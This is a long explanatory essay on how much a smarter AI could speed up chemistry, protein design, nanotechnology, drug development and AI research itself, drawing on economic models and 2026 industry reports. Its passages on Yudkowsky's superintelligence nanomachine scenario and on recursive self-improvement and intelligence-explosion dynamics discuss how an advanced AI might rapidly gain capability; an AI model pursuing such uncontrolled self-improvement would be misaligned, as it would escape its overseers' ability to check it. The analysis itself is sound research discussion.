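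Such calculations can sometimes replace a difficult measurement. Cyclobutadiene, a ring of four carbon atoms, can switch between two rectangular shapes. Experiments had shown only that the energy barrier to this switch was between 1.6 and 10 kcal/mol. Jiang and colleagues calculated 9.2 kcal/mol, within 0.3 of the best results from two quite different methods. But all of these results are for small molecules. Nobody has shown that the computation needed grows as slowly for every material, and if it grows as the 5.2th power of the system's size, a system ten times as large needs about 160,000 times as much computation.

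### The fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

titotal reminds readers that mathematics limits how accurate an answer can be in a given time, whatever the intelligence of the system that computes it. Such limits surely exist, but even experts can be wrong about where they lie, as a discovery in October 2026 showed.

The logic puzzle 3-SAT asks for values of yes-or-no variables that satisfy every condition in a list. Each condition involves three variables, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". With *n* variables there are 2^*n* combinations to try. Cleverer methods try far fewer, but the proven upper limit on their running time still grows by a constant factor with each extra variable. Around 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that exponential growth is unavoidable. Under their Exponential Time Hypothesis, every method needs at least *c*^*n* steps in the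 worst case, for some constant *c* greater than 1.

The exponential time hypothesis is false. Anthropic's paper *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* describes a method whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than *n*. An internal Claude model found the core of the method on 16 October with no human input. OpenAI released its own refutation ten days later, with a proof in Lean. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to *The Exponential Time Refutation* by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow. Many theorems about the difficulty of other problems assumed the hypothesis or a stronger version of it, so they are no longer evidence of how hard those problems are.

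To illustrate how much such a discovery could change, suppose a computer can perform 2^50 steps, about 10^15. A method that needs 2^*n* steps can then handle 50 variables, and tripling the computing power raises that to 51. If a new method needed only 2^√*n* steps, the same computer could handle 2,500 variables, and tripling its power would raise that to about 2,660. The new method would add far more variables than tripling the power, and it would increase the gain from tripling from one variable to about 160.

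Whether P equals NP remains open. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. NP is the class of problems whose answers a computer can check that quickly. 3-SAT is one of the hardest problems in NP, so a method that always solved it in at most a fixed power of *n* steps would prove that P equals NP. Even 2^√*n* eventually outgrows every fixed power of *n*, and with a million variables it is about 10^301.

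Results like these concern the worst case, which may be rare in practice. Engineers had long used programs that solve 3-SAT puzzles with hundreds of thousands of variables from chip design, and the new method may well be slower than those programs on such puzzles. In 1998 computer scientists proved that finding a protein's best-folded shape is as hard as any problem in NP, even in a toy model where the protein is a string of two kinds of bead on a grid. But AlphaFold predicts the shapes of most natural proteins well, because evolution has favoured proteins that fold reliably and the hardest cases seldom occur in nature.

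The same caution applies to electrons. Norbert Schuch and Frank Verstraete proved in 2009 that computing the exact functional of DFT for every system would be hard even for a quantum computer, on standard assumptions. Chemists only need it for substances that someone might make, and Skala's results suggest that many of those are much easier. An AI could also choose to work with materials that are easy to calculate, but that would exclude some of the most valuable ones. In high-temperature superconductors, for example, the electrons interact so strongly that the usual approximations fail.

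### Proteins that bind and proteins that don't

Protein design still requires much testing, even when the predictions are fairly good. A designer often wants a protein that binds to a particular target, such as a molecule on the surface of a virus. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, from November 2026, describes how its general-purpose models designed such proteins by reasoning and writing code. Specialised biology models helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding for all five targets, but only about 11% of the designs bound, according to a summary by UA.News of a report in Nature.

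Specialised tools had already reached similar success rates. RFdiffusion, which David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington published in 2023, had a success rate of 19% on five targets, though the two figures are hard to compare because the targets and tests differed. A general-purpose model can now do much of the work.

The other 89% had also looked promising on the computer. Binding strength is hard to predict because it depends on a small difference between two large energies, that of the molecules bound together in water and that of the molecules apart in water. At room temperature, an error of 1.4 kcal/mol in that difference makes the predicted strength wrong by a factor of ten.

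Tripling the odds that a design binds would raise the success rate from 11% to 27%. If each design succeeds or fails independently, a laboratory must test 20 designs at the lower rate, or eight at the higher rate, to have a 90% chance that at least one binds. Testing fewer designs saves some money but little time, since a laboratory can test dozens of proteins side by side. A team with the weaker designer can therefore make up the difference by ordering more samples.

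A protein that binds its target may still be useless because it falls apart in storage or sticks to other molecules too. A medicine must also go through years of clinical testing.

### Self-replicating nanomachines

The engineer Eric Drexler argued in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that physics permits molecule-sized machines that build things, including copies of themselves, by putting molecules together one at a time. Living cells already do something similar, since they copy themselves and their ribosomes assemble proteins according to genetic instructions. Drexler thinks machines made of stiffer materials, such as diamond, could go well beyond what cells can do.

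Stiffness matters because heat makes every small object jitter. If a tool has stiffness *s* and temperature *T*, heat typically moves its tip by

√( *k*<sub>B</sub>*T* / *s* )

where *k*<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant. For a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre at room temperature, this comes to 0.02 nanometres, about an eighth of the distance between neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond. Drexler concludes that a stiff enough tool could put a molecule in the right place almost every time.

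The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon. In *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (2001), he calculated that a single machine placing a billion atoms per second would need 19 million years to make about 30 grams of anything. Nanomachines would therefore have to copy themselves to be useful. If each made a copy every second, about 10^18 of them would exist after a minute and could together make the 30 grams in less than a thousandth of a second.

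Smalley thought that such machines were impossible for two reasons. To control a chemical reaction, a machine would have to guide every atom near the reaction site, but its "fingers" would themselves be made of atoms, so there would be no room for enough of them. The atoms being moved would also stick to the fingers and not come off. Drexler replied that ribosomes have no fingers and still build proteins. Smalley answered that ribosomes work in water, and that a machine that worked the same way could make only the kinds of material that living things make.

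Smalley's objections are strong against a machine that could put any atom anywhere, but weaker against one that uses a few reliable reactions, which is closer to what Drexler had in mind. In 1999 Hyojune Lee and Wilson Ho used the tip of a microscope to bond a single carbon monoxide molecule to an iron atom, so a single "finger" can sometimes control a reaction. But they worked close to absolute zero and made one bond at a time. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet predict how fast or reliable such manufacturing might become. Nobody has built a self-replicating machine of the kind Drexler described.

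Yudkowsky goes further than Drexler. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that a superintelligence could design proteins on a computer, have a laboratory make them, and use them to build nanomachines that would then build better ones, all with hardly any trial and error.

*Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* argues that some of the facts needed to design nanomachines that work the first time are missing. An experienced engineer can design a circuit board that works the first time, but only because other people have thoroughly tested every component. Nanomachines have no tested components. The essay argues that simulation probably couldn't supply these facts, since physicists still rely on measurements to describe many complex systems whose basic laws they know.

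A commenter under the essay, apparently Yudkowsky, replies that the same reasoning would have ruled out AlphaFold in 2008. This is a good argument against being sure that a problem is beyond computation. But AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that people had measured over about five decades, and no such collection exists for nanomachines. The commenter's second argument, that a designer can choose the easy cases, is better. Like protein designers today, a superintelligence would not need to predict how every protein folds, only to find a few that fold predictably.

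Another commenter quotes Drexler's observation in his later book *Radical Abundance* (2013) that nobody calculates the strength of a particular grade of steel. Engineers look it up in a table or pull on a sample until it breaks. The commenter takes this as evidence that people can design things successfully with incomplete knowledge. That is true, but people had to measure the values in the table by breaking samples.

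titotal divides Yudkowsky's scenario into stages, each of which relies on the predictions made for the one before, and estimates a chance above 99% that at least one of them is beyond practical computation. That number is a guess, but the success rate of protein designs can illustrate how errors compound. Suppose that a nanomachine needs five new kinds of part, and that each design for a part has an independent 11% chance of working. If nobody can test anything until the machine is complete, as with the unchecked steps of a proof, it works about once in 62,000 attempts. A designer with three times the odds on each part succeeds about once in 690. But an ordinary designer who can test 40 designs for each part has a 95% chance of finding a working version of all five. In this example, a laboratory is worth far more than a threefold advantage.

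Yudkowsky has in mind a system with much more than a threefold advantage. If its design for each part had a 99% chance of working, it would also have a 95% chance of success without any tests. It could improve its chances with spare parts and alternative designs. To reach 99% for each part, though, it would have to predict how parts that nobody has ever made would behave, and chemists have checked their methods mostly on substances that already exist.

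## Developing a drug

Drug developers have to find out what a new drug does in cells, animals and people, and they can't get results faster than cells grow and patients respond. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) says the whole process takes up to 15 years and costs up to $2.6 billion per drug. A more intelligent system could shorten the time people spend thinking and choose drugs that are more likely to pass their tests.

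### From target to approval

Development starts with a target, usually a protein that contributes to a disease. Researchers look for a molecule that acts on it, then alter the molecule until it is potent and stable enough to try in a body. These early stages need the most thought, but they also involve waiting. Making a molecule and testing it on cells can take weeks, and animal tests take months. The drug then goes through three phases of trials in people and a review by a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

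| Stage | People tested | Average length | Share that go on | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 | 2.3 years | 52% | Raising the dose in steps and watching for harm |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred | 3.6 years | 29% | Finding patients, treating them and seeing if they improve |
| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 3.3 years | 58% | The same, with more patients and longer follow-up |
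| Review | None | 1.3 years | 91% | Reading and checking |

The trial sizes are FDA figures listed in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The lengths and success rates come from an analysis of 2011 to 2020 by BIO, an American biotechnology trade group. The success rates multiply to 7.9%, so about one in 13 drugs that enter human trials reaches the market. The FDA's rough figures for the three phases (70%, 33%, and 25% to 30%) imply about 6%.

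The stages of clinical testing last much longer than the trials. The FDA says a Phase 2 trial takes between several months and two years, while BIO puts the average for the whole stage at 3.6 years. Much of the extra time is probably spent planning, raising money, negotiating with hospitals and deciding whether to continue. A faster thinker could shorten some of that work.

Suppose that thinking takes up a quarter of the 15 years and waiting takes up the rest. Threefold speed cuts the thinking from 3.75 years to 1.25, so the drug arrives after 12.5 years. Computer engineers know this arithmetic as Amdahl's law. If a share *s* of the time speeds up by a factor λ, then

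speed-up = 1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/λ)

which here gives 1.2. Even infinitely fast thought would speed development up by only a third. The quarter is a guess, but it would have to be far too low for threefold speed to make a dramatic difference.

Tripling the odds that a drug gets through human testing would be worth more, raising its chance from 7.9% to about 20%. A company without this advantage could match it by taking three drugs into trials instead of one, but it would have to pay for three sets of trials, and the drugs would have to fail independently, which they often don't. About a quarter of the drug-target pairs in development in 2024 involved just 37 targets, each with more than 50 drugs aimed at it, according to an essay by Daphne Koller, who runs the drug company insitro, cited in *AI in Drug R&D* (Shaywitz, 2026). If one of those targets does not drive the disease, all the drugs aimed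 at it for that disease are likely to fail.

Better judgement would help most in Phase 2. Tripling the odds of success in that phase alone would raise a drug's overall chance of success to 15%, compared with 11% or 12% for the same improvement in Phase 1 or Phase 3. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), a review led by Andreas Bender and co-written by Shaywitz, also finds that improvements around Phase 2 would have the greatest effect.

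### AI-designed drugs in late 2026

No AI-designed drug had full FDA approval as of October 2026, according to the software vendor IntuitionLabs (2026). Three drugs that AI helped to find or improve are in the last stages of development.

| Drug | Condition | Stage | Next result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib | Psoriasis | FDA review | Decision due in mid-March 2027 |
| GB-0895 | Severe asthma | Two Phase 3 trials of 786 people each | Late 2028 to early 2029 |
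| Rentosertib | Scarring of the lungs | Phase 3 trial of about 320 people | October 2029 |

Zasocitinib clearly works. In its two main trials, about 70% of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. Pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports that in a direct comparison with an existing drug for the same target, zasocitinib cleared the skin completely in 35% of patients, compared with 14% for the existing drug. It is doubtful that AI deserves the credit, because Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered the drug, used physics-based simulation together with machine learning on a target that was already known. Nimbus's research president rejects the label "first AI-approved drug". Nimbus identified the compound in 2020, so the FDA's decision will come more than six years after the discovery.

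Rentosertib fits the label better, because generative AI produced both the target and the molecule. IntuitionLabs reports that in a Phase 2 trial of 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98.4 millilitres over 12 weeks on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 on placebo. In the Phase 3 trial, each patient is treated for one year. The first patient received a dose in September 2026, but the main results are expected three years later, so recruiting patients and analysing the results take longer than the treatment. Using more hospitals could shorten that part. Recruitment is also slow for GB-0895, whose developer expects enrolment alone to take more than two years.

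Some AI drug projects have also failed. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug for the nerve disease ALS, but it did not get past an early trial. Fortune (2025) describes a drug from Recursion, for a disorder of the brain's blood vessels, that proved safe but showed little evidence of working. Bilodeau notes that AI-discovered drugs do better than others in Phase 1 but may lose this advantage later. That pattern makes sense because Phase 1 mainly tests whether people tolerate the molecule, which depends on its design. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients, so even a perfect molecule will fail if it acts on the wrong target.

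Investors have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026, *AI is not yet driving drug development*), but very few of the resulting medicines have got past Phase 2. Koller's explanation is that most of the progress has been in making molecules for a known mechanism, while finding the mechanism that causes the disease is harder. Shaywitz points out that databases already list more than a million molecules that act on some biological target, but only a few thousand drugs are on the market.

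### Amodei's five limits

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei applies the economic concept of marginal return, the extra output from one more unit of an input, to intelligence. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots, so the marginal return to pilots is low. Amodei proposes asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon.

How much greater intelligence helps depends on what else limits the work, and Amodei names five possible limits. Experiments take time, since one on mice can't run faster than mouse biology allows, and many must be done in sequence. Data may be missing or too noisy to isolate the effect of interest. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. People impose constraints, such as legal requirements for clinical trials. Finally, the laws of physics are absolute. Amodei expects more intelligent systems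 to find ways around many of these limits over time, for instance by inventing a cell test that replaces an animal test.

Amodei nevertheless forecasts that "powerful AI" could achieve the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed, so the forecast concerns an advantage far greater than threefold. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) repeats the definition, including a caveat that the physical world's response time may limit the system.

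The argument for it rests on a few discoveries, about one a year, that Amodei thinks drive more than half of progress in biology. Most are new methods of measuring or changing living things. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or money. Many also came years after they became possible. Amodei's example is CRISPR, which bacteria use to defend themselves against viruses. People took 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes.

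Researchers noticed unusual repeated sequences in bacterial DNA in 1987, showed by experiment that they were part of a defence against viruses in 2007, and developed the CRISPR gene-editing tool from that system in 2012. They needed some of those 25 years to sequence enough viruses and bacteria to see the connection between them. A better thinker might have saved several years, but probably not all 25.

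Amodei does not expect a hundredfold speed-up, because a century of progress in one year would require too many experiments to work the first time. Clinical trials seem less of an obstacle to Amodei, who blames much of their slowness on drugs that barely work. The statistics support this. To have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit of size *d*, measured in standard deviations, a simple trial needs about

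16 / *d*²

patients in each group. A benefit of 0.2 requires about 400 patients per group and a benefit of 0.6 requires about 45, so a drug that works three times as well needs a ninth of the patients. That saves years of recruiting, though each patient's treatment may take just as long.

COVID-19 vaccines show how fast the process can go. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design within two days of the virus's genome becoming public in January 2020, building on years of research on related viruses. The vaccine received emergency authorisation in December, and manufacturing and testing took up nearly all of the time in between. Amodei counts nine months to approval and thinks it should arguably have taken about two. But people received the two doses three or four weeks apart, and the FDA wanted the typical participant followed for two months after the second dose to catch side effects. Approval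 after two months would have meant doing without most of that evidence.

### Jones's model of research

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, turns Amodei's question into a formula. Benjamin Jones, the economist who measured the burden of knowledge, divides research into tasks. Machines do some of them and people do the rest. "Machines" include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI. A laboratory with a fixed budget divides its money among the tasks so as to make the fastest progress. If the machines become λ times as productive, progress speeds up by a factor of

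[1 − *s* × (1 − λ^(−*b*))]^(−1/*b*), where *b* = θ / (θ − 1)

Here *s* is the share of research spending that went to machines before the improvement. The bottleneck parameter θ describes how far strength at one task can make up for weakness at another, with 1 meaning completely. The lower θ is, the more the weakest tasks limit overall progress, and if θ is zero or less, total failure at any one task stops all progress.

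Jones's central values are θ = −1, which makes *b* one half, and *s* = ⅓, because wages make up about two-thirds of research spending. For a threefold rise in productivity, λ^(−*b*) is 1/√3, or 0.577, and the speed-up is

[1 − ⅓ × (1 − 0.577)]^(−2) = 0.859^(−2) ≈ 1.35

If AI does only half of the machine tasks, and the microscopes and centrifuges stay the same, *s* is effectively one sixth and the speed-up is 1.16.

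AI can also take over tasks from people. Let γ be the share of all tasks that machines do at first and ρ the fraction of the human tasks that people keep. The speed-up is then

[λ^(−*b*) × *s* × (1 − ρ(1 − γ)) / γ + ρ(1 − *s*)]^(−1/*b*)

The last row of the table uses γ = ½ and ρ = 0.1, so machines start with half of the tasks and later take on 90% of the rest.

| What improves | Threefold productivity | Unlimited productivity |
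|---|---|---|
| Half of the machine tasks | 1.16 | 1.44 |
| All machine tasks | 1.35 | 2.25 |
| All machine tasks, and machines take over 90% of human tasks | 5.35 | 225 |

Taking over the human tasks without raising productivity would speed progress up 2.0 times. Doing both would yield more than the product of the two separate gains, because the threefold rise in productivity would then apply to nearly all the work.

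Jones takes the value of θ from earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, who estimated it for hundreds of fields from how a team's results depend on its members' track records. In the median field it was about −1, so a team's results are closer to those of its weaker members. These estimates come from teams of people, and machines may combine with people differently. But the exact value hardly matters for a threefold rise in productivity, because with *s* at one third, every θ below zero gives a speed-up between 1.29 and 1.44. The limit on the speed-up from unlimited productivity is much less certain, since it rises from 2.25 at θ = −1 to 3.4 at θ = −½.

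Jones adds that computers can now do matrix calculations in a minute that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, but economics has not sped up to match. Drug research has a similar history. Shaywitz notes that genetic engineering, genome sequencing and automated screening each made some task far faster without obviously increasing the number of drugs per dollar.

Productivity in this model means output per dollar, which is different from intelligence. A chip that runs the same AI at a third of the cost triples productivity without making the AI smarter. Tripling the AI's speed also triples productivity if the faster system costs no more to run. Tripling its odds of success usually raises productivity by less. If 11% of protein designs bind, tripling the odds gives about 2.5 times as many working designs for the same money. If half already bind, it gives only 1.5 times as many.

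The model also treats wages and prices as fixed and describes only the first effect of the improvement, before later discoveries become easier or harder to make. For drugs, its biggest omission is time. The laboratory can move the money it saves on computing to its other tasks, but it can't use that money to make a disease progress faster. Jones's formula is therefore better at predicting how many drugs a given budget produces than how long each one takes. If AI found ten times as many good candidates and companies tested them at the same time, new medicines could eventually arrive ten times as often, even if each still took ten years. The companies would need many more patients willing to join trials.

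On Jones's central values, AI would have to take over more than half of human research tasks to produce the tenfold acceleration Amodei forecasts, no matter how productive it is. Amodei assumes it will, and describes a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments and directs the people or robots who carry them out. Running trials may be harder to hand over to AI. The investor Bijan Salehizadeh told Primack and Rychlewski that AI would probably help with statistics and paperwork but not with the "big stuff" of enrolling patients at hundreds or thousands of sites.

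### Fewer, faster and parallel tests

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that even very fast thinkers must sometimes wait for results. But in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they argue that people overestimate this limit because thought can replace experiments. A better thinker may notice that old observations already contain the answer. It may find a quicker test, run many rough tests in parallel, or combine several in one experiment and separate the results afterwards. It could also build better equipment. They suggest a bacterium that carries the genes for many drugs, so that a laboratory has to fill only one order. A better thinker could also skip the test and build something that works whichever theory is right.

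In medicine, old observations can sometimes replace new experiments. Some people carry a mutation that disables a protein called PCSK9. In 2006 researchers looked at records of Black Americans whom an earlier study had followed for 15 years. Carriers had 28% less of the harmful form of cholesterol and 88% less coronary heart disease. These records indicated the long-term effects of blocking PCSK9 without a new trial. More generally, Eric Minikel and colleagues found in 2024 that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed in human trials when genetic evidence linked their target to the disease. A system that interpreted such evidence better than people do could avoid many failures. It would still have to test the drugs, and the first drugs against PCSK9 didn't reach patients until 2015.

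Yudkowsky and Soares use the Human Genome Project as their example. It finished two years ahead of its 15-year schedule and $300 million under its $3 billion budget, and they say better methods let it map most of the genome in the last two years. The project had already announced a draft of about 90% of the genome in June 2000, almost three years before it finished, but they are right that the pace rose sharply once the equipment improved. The work could be sped up this way because DNA doesn't need time to develop and a thousand machines can read a thousand pieces of it at once. Ordinary researchers did it by working together in large numbers, without a more intelligent system.

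People have run clinical trials in parallel too. In March 2020 British hospitals began the RECOVERY trial, which compared several COVID-19 treatments with the same group of untreated patients. It had more than 11,000 patients by June, when it showed that the steroid dexamethasone cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. The trial could be quick because it mainly measured whether patients were alive 28 days later.

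For slower diseases, researchers look for a surrogate endpoint, an early sign that stands in for the outcome patients care about. This is the "similarly reliable but faster test" that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind, and it has worked especially well for HIV. Effective treatment lowers the amount of virus in the blood within weeks, and that amount predicts who will later develop AIDS. Once researchers had established this, trials of new HIV drugs could finish in months.

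A surrogate that looks equally sensible can lead doctors to use a drug that kills patients. Heart attack survivors who have many irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so in the 1980s doctors gave them drugs that suppressed those beats. The drugs did so, but when a trial compared two of them with placebo, 63 of 755 treated patients died within an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. A more careful thinker might have suspected the danger, since the drugs also affected the heart in other ways, but would still have needed a trial to find out how many people they killed.

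To show that a surrogate can be trusted, researchers have to record both the early sign and the later outcome in many patients. Shaywitz, who worked on such measures at the drug company Merck, recalls that a company wanted a lot of evidence before it would stop a project because of one, and says that regulators want far more. A company that pays for this work also helps its competitors, so less of it gets done than would benefit patients. A more intelligent system could propose better surrogates, and governments or charities could pay to check them.

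The suggestion to prepare for every possibility instead of testing is much less useful for patients than for satellites, where it works because a satellite can carry two clocks. Taking ten drugs at once brings ten sets of side effects, and the drugs may interfere with one another.

### Waits that remain

A trial can sometimes be shorter if it enrolls more people. If a drug prevents heart attacks at a constant rate, 3,000 patients followed for one year provide as much evidence as 1,000 followed for three. Larger trials are also more likely to reveal rare side effects. A trial needs about 30,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one person in 10,000.

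Neither method works for an effect that takes years to appear. If a drug causes cancer after ten years, a one-year trial won't detect it, even with a million patients. From the 1940s, doctors gave many pregnant women diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic hormone, to prevent miscarriage. In 1971, researchers in Boston linked it to a rare vaginal cancer in the women's daughters. The daughters fell ill between the ages of 15 and 22, so no trial could have observed those cancers sooner.

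Better reasoning could still have prevented most of the harm. A trial in 1953 had already shown that the drug did not prevent miscarriages, and experiments on animals had linked such hormones to cancer. Doctors who took this evidence seriously would have stopped prescribing the drug, even without knowing about the daughters. But the same caution would also lead doctors to reject some useful drugs, because many of those have some worrying results in animals too.

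Slow diseases pose the same difficulty for drugs that do work. Alzheimer's disease begins to change the brain 15 years or more before a person's memory fails. To prove that a drug prevents it, researchers have to treat healthy people and wait to see who falls ill. They can save a lot of time by searching stored blood from old studies for an early sign of the disease. But the heart drugs showed that a drug can improve a sign without improving the outcome it predicts, so researchers still have to follow at least one group of treated patients until the outcome is known.

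Regulation causes some delays, and a system that ignored the law could give people a drug tomorrow, but it would still have to wait ten years to learn whether the drug was safe over that period. A drug against ageing would require the longest wait. Amodei thinks powerful AI might double the human lifespan within 5 to 10 years, but concedes in a footnote that people might not yet know that it had.

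## Improving AI itself

AI research differs from fields such as drug development because its products can help with further research. If AI systems help to build their successors, better systems can build still better ones, a process called recursive self-improvement. I. J. Good predicted in 1965 that it would lead to an "intelligence explosion". A threefold advantage may grow, stay the same or shrink, depending on how strong this feedback loop is and how long each round takes.

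### The research growth equation

The usual starting point is an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. (Benjamin Jones's model of drug research is a different one.) If *A* is the level of technology and *L* is the number of researchers, then

progress per year = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

Here δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. λ describes how much researchers duplicate one another's work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles progress, and if it is lower, some of their effort is duplicated. β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, they add the same amount every year, so the percentage growth shrinks.

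If λ is ½, output rises with the square root of the number of researchers, so tripling them gives √3, or about 1.73, times the progress. Tripling progress would take nine times as many researchers. If β is also 1, percentage growth returns to its original rate once technology reaches about 1.73 times its starting level.

The equation changes if AI does all the research. Let *A* now measure how efficiently the AI runs. Doubling *A* doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can support, so *L* is proportional to *A*, and

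progress per year = *c* × *A*^(1 + λ − β)

If two companies have the same number of chips but one has AI three times as efficient as the other's, the leader's percentage growth is 3^(λ − β) times its rival's. With λ at ½ and β at 1, that is 0.58, so the lead shrinks even if the companies learn nothing from each other. The lead stays threefold if λ equals β and widens if λ is larger than β.

### How fast ideas run out

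*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on these numbers. Its main source is a study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of historical data from three subfields of AI research. The central estimates of λ divided by β range from 1.2 to 1.9. On average, λ was 1.40 and β was 1.01, which would make the leader in the example grow 1.53 times as fast as its rival. Each doubling of efficiency would take 76% as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months if nothing else slowed it.

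These estimates are very uncertain, and for two of the three subfields the plausible range extends well below 1. The average λ is also suspiciously high. At 1.40, doubling the researchers would multiply progress by 2.6, although λ is supposed to capture how much researchers duplicate each other's work. Computing power grew quickly over the same period, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from having more chips. Chan and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, a threefold lead would stay almost exactly threefold.

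OpenAI's chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI systems cost no more to run than current ones. The chips can generate about 10^13 tokens a day, and an AI system needs roughly 500,000 tokens to do a day of a researcher's work.

More copies of an AI system may be less useful than a better system. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes greater efficiency, which lets the same chips do more of the work that AI can already do, from greater capability, which reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. Chan and colleagues suggest that even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius. If they can't, the equation underestimates what a more intelligent system would add.

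### Ord's generation time

AI improves in steps, whereas Jones's equation treats progress as continuous. Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the generation time, meaning the time one cycle of the feedback loop takes, matters more than the size of each improvement.

Ray Solomonoff, whose method of prediction Yudkowsky uses as a yardstick, proposed a simple model of an explosion in 1985. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years and that AI takes over the research behind this. After the first doubling, the AI researchers work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

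2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

After four years, the computers would be infinitely fast. Ord proves that growth can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the generation times add up to a finite total, as they do here, and the improvements add up to infinity. If every generation takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number fit before any date, and each adds a finite amount, so growth stays finite. Even generation times that shrink towards zero may not shrink fast enough. For example, generations of 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ of a year, and so on, add up to an infinite time.

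If no round in Solomonoff's model can take less than three months, then after four years the computers are 32 times as fast as at the start, instead of infinitely fast. They then keep doubling in speed every three months, a 16-fold improvement each year. Ord expects real growth to follow a similar pattern, speeding up as machines replace people in the loop, settling at a faster steady rate, and eventually leveling off. Such growth could still be dangerous, since even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

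A cycle of improvement takes much longer in some parts of AI development than in others. An AI system can take seconds to rewrite the software around a model, but improving how companies train a new model takes months, and replacing the most advanced method of printing chips takes decades. The fastest cycles change only a small part of the whole, so Ord expects them to run out of improvements quickly.

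The largest training runs can take three months or more. If a round of improvement consists of three months of thinking and a three-month training run, thinking three times as fast shortens the round from six months to four, so a company completes three rounds a year instead of two. It could save more time by making training more efficient, or by improving an existing model instead of training a new one.

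### Can thinking replace experiments?

Researchers test most ideas for improving AI by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. If better thinking can't replace those experiments, millions of AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips.

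Economists usually express the bottleneck parameter from Benjamin Jones's model as an elasticity of substitution. The inputs are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case the scarcer input limits the result. The table shows how much research speeds up if thinking and computing power start out equally important and the number of chips stays the same.

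| Elasticity of substitution | Three times the thinking | Unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (substitutes) | 1.87 times | No limit |
| ½ (complements) | 1.5 times | 2 times |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between staff and computing power with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. If a company relies much more on chips and less on people when computing becomes cheaper relative to staff, the two are probably substitutes. They were substitutes in the paper's basic model but complements in a second model, which accounts for how large the leading AI models had become.

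The models differ in their assumptions about what counts as a useful experiment. If tests on small AI models show what will work in large ones, cheaper computing allows more experiments. But if a test must be nearly as large as the model it is meant to improve, experiments need more computing power as models grow, so the same chips can run fewer of them. Researchers already make some predictions from very small models, but nobody knows how far this can go. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could find out by giving teams random amounts of staff and computing power, or more cheaply by asking managers what they would achieve with twice as much of either.

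As in Benjamin Jones's model, the exact value matters little for a threefold advantage, but it matters enormously for a workforce of millions.

### What AI companies reported in 2026

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its software, up from a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also reports that the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but warns that this overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that Claude made them about four times as productive, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August.

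OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that AI agents at the company were doing 3.1 days of work for every day of human work by mid-August. But someone had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. People also still set the priorities and judged the results.

AI does best where a computer can score the result. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude tries to speed up a program that trains a small AI model, and it can time each change before trying the next. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast on average.

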